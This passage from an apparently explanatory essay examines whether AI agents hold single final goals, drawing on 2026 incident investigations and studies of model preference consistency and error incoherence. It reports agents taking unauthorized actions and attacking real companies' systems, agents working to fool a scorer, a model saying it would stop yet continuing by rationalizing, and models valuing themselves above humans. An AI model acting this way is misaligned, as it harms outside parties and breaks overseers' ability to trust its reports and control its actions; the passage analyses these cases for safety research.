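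The third explanation is that the agents misjudged their situation. This fits Opus 4.7 and the research model fairly well, since both usually stopped once the facts were unmistakable. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because strong hints that the target was real changed what it said but not what it did. In a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, so not every case involved a hidden connection.

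The Hugging Face agents made a different mistake. They feared a second check that OpenAI's version of the exercise didn't include, and could have passed by handing in the strings they already had. This explains why they thought they needed the attack, but not why they were willing to carry it out, since they knew that Hugging Face was real and that nobody had authorized them to enter its systems. A permissive filter, strengthened by training that rewarded persistence, seems a more likely explanation for their willingness. OpenAI calls the research model "highly-persistent", but METR's investigation did not cover how it became so.

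These findings count against the fourth premise of the argument from relevance, that learned values stop any one goal from overriding everything else. The models had learned that breaking into a company is wrong, and they often wrote that it was. But this knowledge seldom changed what they did unless someone had recently stated the relevant fact or rule plainly.

### Whether models rank outcomes consistently

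An agent with a final goal should have the same preferences each time it is asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent the preferences of 23 language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models which of two they preferred, "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, and repeated the questions.

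They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. With a gap of 1 between the averages and both spreads equal to 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time. With a gap of 3, it should do so about 98% of the time. The better such scores fit, the closer the model comes to having a single ranking.

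Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. They counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also report troubling values, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

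A consistent ranking doesn't imply a single goal. Someone who cares about family, music and clean rivers can rank 500 outcomes without contradiction, and so can an agent that wants only paperclips. The result therefore fits agents with many concerns at least as well as agents with one. The format may also exaggerate how definite the preferences are, because a model that doesn't care either way still has to answer "A" or "B". Asking in both orders removes only some of that false precision.

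A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to its conduct. In the replays, Anthropic asked its research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those cases it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did.

### Whether failures point in one direction

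*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looked at mistakes instead of preferences. The title comes from a theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes them less well. If the theory is right, capable agents are unlikely to be single-minded maximizers because they would have trouble sticking to any goal, which is quite different from Heylighen's reason.

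The researchers gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. If the paperclip agent melted down the railway every time we restarted it, that error would be bias. If it made a different mistake each time, such as melting down the railway once and emailing the wrong supplier the next time, most of its error would be variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

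Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The models' errors were more incoherent on problems that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder problems take longer, so difficulty might have explained this result. The researchers therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

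Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were less consistent or about the same, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

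However, error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model's behaviour varies less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.08. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the large model has less than half the variance and a quarter of the total error. Variance is also easier to remove than bias, because averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. Averaging works well for exam questions but poorly when an agent's first attempt has already changed its environment.

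A more serious limitation is that these tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no meaningful mismatch between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. Where such a mismatch exists, Hägele and colleagues expect it to cause most of the errors of very capable models, as other sources of error shrink. They also tested language models from 2025, and agents have since become far better at long tasks.

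In the incidents of 2026, agents seem to have pursued the wrong thing more consistently than the hot mess theory would suggest. Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise in four runs, and each time it mistook the same real company for its target and attacked it. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unintended aim of fooling the scorer. Agents were also often confused, but mostly about how to achieve their aims. Some crashed their own runs, and some formed theories that later evidence refuted.

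Neither investigation established that the agents had a goal that outlasted their task. Anthropic found no sign of one, and METR studied about a week in which virtually all the agents had the same kind of exercise. This may not reassure a paperclip company, whose agent would have a single instruction that stayed in force for years. An agent that is single-minded only until its task ends could then behave much like one with a final goal. The runs in these incidents lasted from about ten hours to several days, so they don't show whether an agent would keep to one aim for years.
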